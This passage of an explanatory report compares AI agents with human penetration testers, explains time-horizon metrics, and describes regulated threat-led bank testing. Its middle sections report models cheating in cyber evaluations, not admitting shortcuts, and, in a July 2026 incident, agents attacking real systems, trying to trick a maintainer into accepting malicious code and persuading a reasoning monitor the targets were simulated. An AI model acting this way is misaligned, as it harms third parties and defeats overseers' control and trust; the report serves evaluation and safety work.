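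Others think the tests understate the danger because evaluators cap the budget and use simple harnesses. The consultancy Booz Allen, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk" and that evaluators should measure the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. GPT-5.5 succeeded on the sixth long task once AISI removed the budget cap, and extra tokens improved results on The Last Ones. Both findings support the point about budgets. There is less evidence on harnesses, since few published tests change the harness and keep the model fixed.

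On a monitored network, a bigger token budget might lower an agent's score, because an agent that uses the extra tokens to try more things gives the defenders more to notice. It might also use them to plan more carefully and attract less attention. The published experiments don't show which effect is stronger, because AISI varied the budget on networks without active defenders, while Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues studied the effect of adding defenders.

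Both criticisms can be right about the same test, because capping the budget underestimates the model's ability while leaving out defenders overestimates its chances against a good security team. How much each error matters depends on the organisation. For a bank whose staff monitor its network around the clock, the lack of defenders probably matters more. The wholesaler has nobody monitoring its network overnight, so an undefended range is a fairly realistic test of its risk, and the capped budget matters more.

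## How do AI agents compare with human testers on the same work?

Most of the results so far compare one model with another. A company choosing between an agent and a hired tester needs a comparison with people, and so does a government trying to judge what agents add to the abilities of existing attackers. Researchers compare AI with people in three ways, which answer different questions:

- They set an agent and a person to work on the same target and see who finds more. This shows whether the agent could replace the person.
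- They give an AI system to some people but not to others. The difference in results, called uplift, shows what AI adds to a person's ability.
- They express an agent's results in human working time, for instance by estimating that it can complete tasks that take an expert an hour. This puts different models on one scale, but the agent and the expert may never face each other.

An agent can do well on one comparison and poorly on another. For example, it might beat most professionals when it works alone but give little uplift to a novice who doesn't know what to ask it.

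### Ten professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared how ten professionals and AI agents searched for vulnerabilities in a large research university's live computer science networks, which have about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Each professional worked for up to ten hours and received a flat $2,000.

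The researchers tested six existing agents and their own harness, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

Each valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to detect and exploit. These are eight of the 15 ranked results:

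| Rank | Tester | Valid findings | Severity | Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Human | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Human | 13 of 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Human (lowest) | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
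| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The one who beat it had studied the university's public systems before the test began, so the agent might have come first under equal conditions.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers awarded points. The fourth-place tester had 13 valid findings and the highest severity total, but lost points for confirming vulnerabilities without exploiting them. A client who mainly wanted a list of serious problems to fix might have preferred that tester's report to the agent's.

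Agents made false reports at a higher rate than people did. Reviewers rejected two of the 71 findings that people submitted, compared with two of 11 from the mixed version of ARTEMIS and five of 11 from the GPT-5 version. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed.

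Lin and colleagues put the cost of ARTEMIS at $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The mixed-model version, which came second, cost $59 an hour. If spending was steady over ten hours of work, each valid finding cost about $30 with the GPT-5 version and $66 with the mixed-model version. At $60 an hour, an average human participant would have cost $87 per finding. The agents' figures exclude pay for the researcher who watched each agent throughout and the IT employee who monitored the network.

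### What the agents and the people missed

Eight of the ten professionals found a web page that let anyone take control of Windows machines. Using the page required a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS handled badly. ARTEMIS reported minor configuration mistakes in the same product and moved on. However, it broke into an old server that none of the professionals got into, because their browsers would not load its outdated pages, while ARTEMIS could connect from the command line.

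The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising a promising target than exploiting one. The large effect of hints in *AgentCyberRange* is consistent with this conclusion.

The study is also one of the few to change the harness while keeping the model fixed. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. On the Cybench puzzles, it solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. The harness probably matters more on a large network than on a short puzzle because the agent has to keep working for longer. Codex stopped on its own after less than 20 minutes on the university network, and CyAgent after just under two hours.

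The test conditions helped the agents somewhat. The IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The time limit may have held the human testers back, since most professional tests last one to two weeks. Each agent's score came from a single run, so chance could have moved its rank several places. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and I expect current ones to do better.

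### Agents in hacking competitions

Competitions provide many more human opponents. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports that PentestGPT v2, an agent running Claude Opus 4.1, entered a season of Hack The Box, a platform where people practise breaking into machines. The season ran from May to August 2025 and featured 13 new machines with no published solutions. The agent broke into ten of them and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. It solved all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two in the hardest category.

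The paper's results don't support its suggestion that the agent is ready for typical company targets. Each machine in its test was a separate puzzle with a solution, whereas the university network had thousands of machines and no guarantee that any particular one was vulnerable. The results are also weaker evidence because many of the participants were presumably hobbyists.

In a later contest, NeuroGrid, about 73% of 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The advantage was smaller among higher-ranked teams. Teams chose whether to use AI, and those willing to set up an agent may have been more skilled or determined to begin with.

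### What AI adds to a person

A controlled study can avoid this problem if it is designed well. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 Meta employees worked on hacking challenges for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with both a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. Because everyone had the model in the second hour, its effect is hard to separate from the effects of practice or tiredness.

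*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people took part. Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds, but none were expert attackers. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half worked without AI. The participants attempted three complete attack chains.

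On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. Hardly anyone completed the two harder chains, with or without AI.

This result doesn't rule out a benefit from AI. If about half of the participants were novices, the margin of error on their 18-point gain would have been roughly 20 points either way, so the trial couldn't distinguish a large benefit from none. The results on the harder chains were even less informative, because almost everyone in both groups failed, and a moderate benefit wouldn't show up in the completion rate.

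Novices' gains with AI were largest on the first questions in each chain, possibly because AI taught them the basics or encouraged them to continue. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, although these differences weren't significant either. Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

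### The same challenges without the people

Sperisen and colleagues at RAND then gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the earlier trial had eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in the agent's prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

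The two results are compatible, because the trial measured uplift and the later study measured what an agent could do by itself. The later study also used newer models, and its agent could run commands itself, while a chatbot's user has to carry out its advice. RAND didn't test the older models in Claude Code, so its results can't separate the effect of the newer models from that of the harness. The ARTEMIS comparison suggests that the harness explains at least part of the difference.

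Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible given how simple the prompts were, but no novices took part in the second study, and a novice might not notice when a process is stuck. The result also doesn't show that the agent beats professionals, because the trial had excluded them. Some of the agent's times may also be too short, because one model built on another model's earlier progress.

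### People with AI, people without it and an agent alone

A more recent experiment made both kinds of comparison on one network. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, sorted 40 participants into 20 pairs with similar experience of penetration testing and randomly gave one person in each pair access to AI. Everyone had eight hours to test a simulated company network, in which outsiders could directly reach only an outer zone. The people with AI used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. The researchers also ran the same agent once without a person:

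| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got findings on internal machines | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the agreed scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs, far too many to be due to chance. Reviewers had to check 411 possible findings from the AI group and rejected about a quarter, compared with 139 from the group without AI, of which they rejected about a fifth.

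Whether the agent did better than people depends on the measure. It scored higher than the average of either group, but it never got beyond the outer zone, where it kept working on one application and found many separate flaws. One participant's model got stuck on the same application, but the participant told it to go back to a different one and got into the internal network that way. A single route to the bank details would be more serious for the wholesaler than 22 flaws in its website.

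The highest score, 158, went to a person working without AI, while the highest with AI was 135. People without AI also made 16 distinct findings that nobody with AI made, including ten of high severity and one critical. Participants with AI tended to follow similar routes, and 12 of the 13 who reached the internal network got in through the same application. An organisation whose testers all used the same model might therefore miss some serious flaws.

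Yu and colleagues' results do not show that an agent needs a person to get into an internal network. The team used one model, chosen partly because it seldom refused security work, and ran it alone only once. The two Astra models later took over the research part of Zero Energy with no human guidance, although they had an accidental head start.

### How a time horizon is calculated

Head-to-head studies are slow, and each covers only a few models. A time horizon lets evaluators compare many models using one set of human times. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed the method for software tasks, and AISI applies it to cyber tasks as follows:

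1. Experts complete tasks of different lengths while evaluators time them, or experts estimate how long the tasks would take.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and the evaluators record how often it succeeds.
3. The evaluators fit an S-shaped curve to the results, with success falling as tasks get longer.
4. They find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

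A common form of the curve is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly one half. For an imaginary model with a horizon of one hour and *b* = 1, it gives:

| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
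| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 6% |

The same model has an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes, so a reader needs to know which threshold an evaluator used. Horizons are measured by how long a task takes a human expert, and an agent may finish an "hour-long" task in five minutes. They also apply only to tasks like those in the test. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resembled AISI's own short ones.

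### A doubling every 4.7 months

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the horizon would grow about 5.9-fold in a year, for example from 16 minutes to about 94 minutes. Leaving out any one model changed the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or yearly growth of between 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold.

In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or 2.8-fold growth a year. The newer estimate may differ partly because it starts later, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The trend in AISI's December 2025 report went back to early 2023, when the 50% horizon was under ten minutes.

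The safety research firm Lyptus Research found a similar difference between periods. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus worked with ten security professionals and used 291 tasks. Lyptus measured a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. The best models it tested, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% horizon of about three hours. Lyptus and AISI used different tasks and thresholds, so their horizons aren't comparable, but both found that horizons have recently grown at least fourfold a year.

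A larger token budget can lengthen a model's horizon as much as months of progress would. In Lyptus's tests, raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. If horizons double every 5.7 months, a gain of that size would otherwise take about ten months. A low cap affects long tasks most. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, no model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A model limited to 2.5 million would therefore fail it regardless of skill.

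Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an exception or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks had become too easy to settle the question.

### When a model solves nearly everything

To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, evaluators need some tasks that it fails. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token cap. The longest would take an expert 12 hours. These results show that its horizon is long but set almost no upper limit on it.

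Suppose a model attempts six ten-hour tasks once each and solves them all. On the curve above, a model with a 100-hour horizon would succeed on 91% of such tasks and solve all six 56% of the time. With a 1,000-hour horizon, those figures would be 99% and 94%. Either model could plausibly get a perfect score, even though one horizon is ten times the other. More attempts would help distinguish them only if the curve kept the same shape beyond ten hours, which no task in the set is long enough to test.

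Adding longer tasks would fix this, but experts would have to complete them. At Lin and colleagues' rate of $60 an hour, timing three people on a 100-hour task would cost $18,000 and take each of them two and a half working weeks. If the horizon grows 5.9-fold a year, it would go from 12 hours to 100 in about 14 months, so the new task would soon be too short as well.

### Whose hours are these?

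Every time horizon depends on who supplies the human completion times. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It had few measured times for the six longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. Expert estimates can differ a lot. Those for The Last Ones are 14 and about 20 hours.

Errors in the human times do less harm if they affect all tasks equally than if they grow with task length. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. But if experts overestimate mainly the times for long tasks, models will seem to progress faster than they do, because each new generation completes more of those tasks.

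The choice of experts also affects the comparison. Some studies take human times from hacking contests. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, relied partly on the time of the first team to solve each challenge. A typical expert working alone would need longer, because that time is the fastest among many teams, whose members may have worked in parallel. Peters accepted that this could help explain why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software work. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) calculated horizons from one contest using different shares of the top human teams as the experts, and the estimates changed with the share used.

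Human testers' motivation also affects these comparisons. Lin and colleagues paid participants a flat $2,000, and Yu and colleagues paid about $150 for eight hours of testing. Neither fee depended on what the participants found, whereas a criminal or a researcher hunting for rewards earns more by finding more. The participants might therefore have scored higher with more at stake.

Finally, a tester who already knows the target has an advantage, as the winner on the university network did. An expert new to a system spends much of the recorded time working out what is there, so that time is a reasonable measure for an attack by an outsider. The wholesaler's own administrator, who knows where the backup password is, might need ten minutes for a job that takes an outside expert a day.

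## How does running an automated test differ from directing a human team?

An evaluator running an automated test makes nearly all the decisions beforehand. They write the task, set the budget, start the agent and read the record afterwards. Someone directing a human team keeps making decisions during the test, because a tester can call to ask whether a machine belongs to the client or whether to stop.

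### Repeating a test

An AI agent can attack the same network many times as if for the first time, because it starts every run with no memory of the last. In July 2026 AISI wanted to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, so it had seven models attempt the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs (*Incident Report*). Doing the same with people would take at least 61 testers, since a person can attack each network for the first time only once.

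Agents are also cheaper. An expert paid $60 an hour would cost between $840 and $1,200 to carry out the attack on The Last Ones, depending on which estimate of the working time is right. A run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85.

Automated runs cost little and each one starts fresh, so evaluators can give different models the same test. AISI ran three models on Zero Energy with the same network and objective, so the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models probably reflects differences between the models. Two human teams would differ in experience, mood and luck, and few clients would pay to hire both.

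Evaluators can decide how many runs to do as the results come in. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that keeps testing where an estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. The organiser of a human test usually has to book testers before knowing how many are needed.

### Prohibited shortcuts

An agent may earn its score in a way the evaluator didn't intend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as pursuing the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

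AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat in some of its cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. Common shortcuts included searching the internet for the solution, attacking machines that weren't the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

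These shortcuts corrupt a score because the marking program checks only the flag, not how the agent got it. Suppose an imaginary model makes 100 attempts. It solves the task as intended in 30, gets the flag through a shortcut in 14 and fails in 56. The evaluator could report any of three scores:

| Treatment of the 14 shortcut runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 44% |
| Leave them out | 35% (30 of 86) |
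| Count them as failures | 30% |

Counting the 14 shortcut solutions as successes overstates the model's skill unless it could have solved all 14 without the shortcut, and counting them as failures understates its skill if it could have solved any of them that way. The evaluator can find out by closing the shortcut and rerunning the test, which is practical with an agent.

AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as AISI knows, no successful shortcut has inflated those results. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

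To find shortcuts in large numbers of runs, AISI had another language model read the full record of each one. The team revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on ones people had already identified. The monitor still misses some, so AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

Asking the agent whether it took a shortcut doesn't work, because models did not reliably admit to one and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning isn't enough either, because it often didn't mention the shortcut. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

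Evaluators depend on the record of what the agent did, which can be too long for anyone to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of AI research skills that generated almost 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 650 hours. Language models can summarise such records, but the evaluators still choose what to ask and how to label the answers, so two teams could draw different conclusions from the same run. Pilditch and colleagues built a tool that links each label to the part of the transcript it describes, so a reviewer can check the label.

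### The incident of July 2026

In AISI's comparison of the two ranges, agents whose task was to break into simulated networks and recover a flag also acted against real people and organisations. AISI later identified 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

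Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of affected runs for its model, Claude Mythos 5. Combined with AISI's figures, this gives the following breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

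Mythos 5 left the scope in about one run in five. The table isn't a clean comparison of the models, though, because the runs weren't independent. Some agents used material that others had left online. GPT-5.6 Sol did this, according to OpenAI (2026), and its count might have been lower without the earlier runs. Open internet access undermined one of the main advantages of an automated test, which is that each run starts afresh.

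AISI named several causes:

- It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools.
- In a number of runs, a faulty task prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. This isn't a full explanation, because agents also left the scope in some runs where they had the right instructions.
- Nobody had built monitoring to watch the runs as they happened. AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff then ended all the runs within about an hour.

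OpenAI reports that the prompt also didn't explain how the agents could use the internet, although it named the networks they could attack and several systems they couldn't.

Internet access was the one necessary cause, because the agents could not have reached anyone outside the test without it. The software developer Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI had run the agents "without any form of network sandboxing at all", that is, with no barriers between them and the outside world. AISI had already addressed this kind of criticism in its report, where it said that such settings were common practice and that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough.

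AISI also had an earlier warning that an open internet connection and a faulty task could together cause trouble. Its analysis of cheating describes a test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The agent used an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. AISI responded by further securing its own systems, which did not protect people outside them.

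OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents in which their models acted against real systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's search for such incidents shows that people can draw the wrong conclusion even from a complete record. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a fourth because the search had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

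### What AISI changed, and the realism it gave up

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October AISI announced that it had made three changes, with help from the NCSC, and was resuming most of its testing:

- **Internet access:** AISI tightened its controls on what agents can reach. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber ranges.
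- **Monitoring:** A system watches evaluations as they run and can flag or block actions outside the scope.
- **Design:** Evaluators assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the intended route really does solve the task.

The reason for these changes, as AISI (2026) put it later that month, is that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

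Testing on a closed range is less realistic, since a real attacker can go online for information and tools or write to a company's employees. Both Astra models got through Zero Energy without internet access, so containment didn't hide the jump in capability. But a failure on a closed range is less reassuring than a failure on an open one, because the evaluator can't rule out that the same model would have succeeded with a connection.

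Containment also makes scores more trustworthy in some ways. An agent without internet access can't search for a published solution or use what another agent has left behind. AISI probably gained as much as it lost from containment when measuring technical skill. But a closed range is poorly suited to measuring how well an agent can deceive an employee, because it contains no real employees. Builders can simulate them, but a model may treat a simulated person differently from a real one.

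### What a human team brings

Human testers can use knowledge that isn't in the system they are testing. When AISI searched its own research platform for mistakes, the models had access to the code but had no information about which weaknesses the institute had accepted on purpose, so an experienced engineer had to identify those weaknesses.

People also have to persuade others to act on a finding. In the PHP case, the maintainers had to agree on a fix and large web hosts had to prepare for it. An agent can write a report, but it can't easily settle a disagreement among volunteers or win a hosting company's trust.

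Finally, a human tester can be held responsible for what they did. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two employees of the security firm Coalfire who had entered a courthouse at night. The state's judicial branch had hired the firm to test its security, and the men had a letter confirming this, but the sheriff disputed that the state could authorise a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors dropped the charges in early 2020.

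The two men could show their letter, explain what they were doing and defend themselves in court. After the July incident, AISI had to do all of this. It notified the code-hosting service GitHub and other affected parties, and arranged an independent review by METR. The Iowa case also shows that a contract can leave the limits of a test in dispute even when the testers believe they followed it.

### Do people keep to scope where agents do not?

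The best direct evidence that people keep to the agreed scope better than agents do comes from Yu and colleagues' experiment. Most of the people who used an agent tested systems outside the scope, as did the agent alone, but few of the people without AI did. Both groups of people had the same rules, so putting a person in charge of an agent isn't enough to keep the testing in scope. Perhaps the agent acted faster than they could check, or they assumed it knew the limits.

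A human tester works under several constraints. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in many countries, so the tester needs the client's permission for the test to be legal. A contract sets out which systems the tester may attack and by what methods. A supervisor or the client can order the tester to stop, and a tester who ignores them may lose future work. Some of these constraints have counterparts for AI agents.

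#### Written rules

The task prompt takes the place of a human team's contract, but evaluators haven't always written it as carefully. In Anthropic's four incidents, none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic investigated by restarting its models partway through the original runs and changing the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 continued despite clearer signs that its target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

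A model can understand the rules and still break them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, although Mythos 5 was the most extreme.

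Restarting a run can also show whether good behaviour was luck. One of Anthropic's internal models stopped its attack once it identified the systems as real, as one would want a professional to do. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually kept attacking. Nobody can rerun a human tester's decision, so a client who sees a tester hold back once can't tell how reliable that restraint is.

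#### Penalties and training

Courts can't fine or imprison an AI agent, so the threat of punishment can deter only the people who build and run it. Developers instead try to train models to respect limits. In Anthropic's simulation of a test that couldn't be solved within its scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these results apply to real systems, because the newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

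Newer models can behave worse than older ones. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A client probably wouldn't rehire a human tester who did this in even 30% of exercises.

#### Supervision

Live monitoring is the closest counterpart to supervising a human team, with the advantage that software can check every command an agent issues before it runs. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. A separate monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. A supervisor who relies on the agent's explanations can make the same mistake.

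A supervised human tester who wants to abandon a task can also contact someone, for example by phoning the client. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found no way to do so and went on to break into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI said in August that it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they test unreleased models with safeguards disabled. These agreements cover much of what a contract for a human test would, but they bind the evaluator rather than the AI agent.

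Evaluators can confine an agent to an isolated network so that they don't have to trust it. They lose that protection when they test an organisation's live systems, where a mistake can interrupt a real service and safety depends much more on the people in charge.

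## How do financial supervisors have live systems attacked under control?

In a threat-led penetration test (TLPT), a bank has experts attack its live systems the way its most likely attackers would. A financial authority oversees the test, and nearly everyone at the bank, including the people who defend its network, knows nothing about it.

UK regulators have used a version called CBEST since 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) published its own framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests compulsory for the most important financial firms. The detailed rules, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*, follow TIBER-EU's method. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, the law sets out what a test must achieve and TIBER-EU explains how to carry it out.

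An ordinary penetration test looks for technical flaws, often in a single system. A TLPT also shows whether defenders notice an attack and how they respond. AISI's ranges could not show this because they had no security team.

### Who takes the test and who knows about it

DORA's rules cover systemically important banks, clearing houses and securities depositories, along with the largest exchanges, insurers and payment firms. A payment firm qualifies if it handled more than €150 billion in transactions in each of the previous two years. The authority can exempt a firm if its size or risks don't justify a test. The rules might cover the wholesaler's bank but never the wholesaler itself.

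These firms must take the test at least every three years, though the authority can change the interval. In the UK, regulators choose which firms to test as part of their regular supervision, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. They can also call for a test after an incident, and a firm can ask for one.

Inside the firm, only the board and the small control team that manages the test know about it. The authority, the testers and the company that researches likely attackers also know. They all refer to the test by a code name. The European Commission explains that defenders who knew about a test would be more alert than usual, which would change the result.

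The control team includes people to whom staff would report a serious incident. If the defenders spot the testers and want to call the police, these people can step in. The control team can also halt the test at any time if it might damage a system.

A test manager from the authority follows the test and approves its main steps. If a firm breaks the rules, the authority can refuse to recognise the test. The ECB can also end a test at any of the large banks it supervises and require the bank to repeat it.

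### Choosing functions and flags

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) gives these times for the stages of a test:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to test and hiring the providers | Up to 6 months |
| Researching attackers and writing scenarios | About 4 to 6 weeks |
| Planning the attack | About 2 to 3 weeks |
| Active attack | At least 12 weeks |
| Reports by testers and defenders, and joint replay | Up to 10 weeks |
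| Summary and repair plan | Up to 8 weeks |

If the attack took 12 weeks and every other stage took the longest time shown, the whole test would last about 15 months. The authority also needs time to check the reports before the last stage. CBEST tests take nine to 12 months on average.

The firm first lists its critical functions, those whose failure would seriously harm its finances, its services or its ability to meet its legal obligations. For a bank, making payments would be one. It then identifies the systems that support each function. The ECB suggests including no more than ten functions, and the firm must explain why it left any out. The board approves the list and the authority checks it. In CBEST, the regulator proposes the services to test, so a firm has less chance to leave out one it knows is weak.

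For each system, the control team sets the testers at least one goal, called a flag. Each flag represents something an attacker would want, such as the ability to read confidential data, change records or shut a service down, unlike the flag in a capture-the-flag puzzle, which is a meaningless string. The testers can try to reach a flag through any part of the firm's network, however unimportant, because a real attacker would.

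### From evidence about attackers to a plan

An outside threat intelligence company then researches what an attacker could learn about the firm and who might want to attack it. It looks for leaked passwords, outdated software and revealing posts by employees. It also studies the motives and methods of criminals and hostile states that have attacked similar firms. In CBEST, the intelligence company avoids direct contact with the firm's systems as far as possible, so it doesn't alert the defenders.

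The company uses this research to propose scenarios, and the head of the control team selects at least three. Together, the selected scenarios must cover service interruption, data tampering and loss of confidential information. The testers turn each scenario into a plan with a timetable, a route and flags.

Suppose the wholesaler's bank is preparing for a test. Its researchers find that a criminal group has been breaking into banks through their software suppliers and sending money to its own accounts. They also find that one supplier has remote access to the bank's network. In the scenario, the testers imitate this group, starting from the supplier's access. The flag is the ability to approve a payment, which the testers would prove they had without sending any money.

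The Bank of England calls this kind of link between a threat, a service and a test step the "golden thread". Testers must show which scenario and system each step of their plan relates to. This stops them from spending weeks on a technically interesting weakness that no likely attacker would use to reach anything important.

Scenarios based on past attacks can miss new methods, so TIBER-EU lets one of its three scenarios explore an attack that experts expect but haven't yet seen. CBEST providers must also consider attacks by dishonest employees and through suppliers. The Bank of England values these scenarios because they test controls inside the network, where defences may be weaker than at its edge.

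### Balancing realism and safety

Real attackers may spend months preparing and can ignore the law. To compensate, the firm can give the researchers and testers background information about its systems. The ECB says this should be information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or ethical limits. Deciding what meets that standard takes judgement, and a firm that supplies too much will make its defences look weaker than they are.

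Other limits make the test less realistic but safer. The testers' contract forbids them to destroy equipment, deliberately interrupt a critical function or attack systems outside the scope. They may deceive employees, within agreed limits, but may not bribe or threaten them. Before the test, the firm must make sure it can restore the systems from backups.

A test can't safely include the final step of a destructive attack. In CBEST, the testers may reach a position from which they could do the damage, then stop. The Bank of England acknowledges that this has less impact than a full test. The test shows whether an attacker could get that far, but not how long the firm would take to restore its services. The Bank suggests that firms explore such scenarios separately.

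### Twelve weeks of attack

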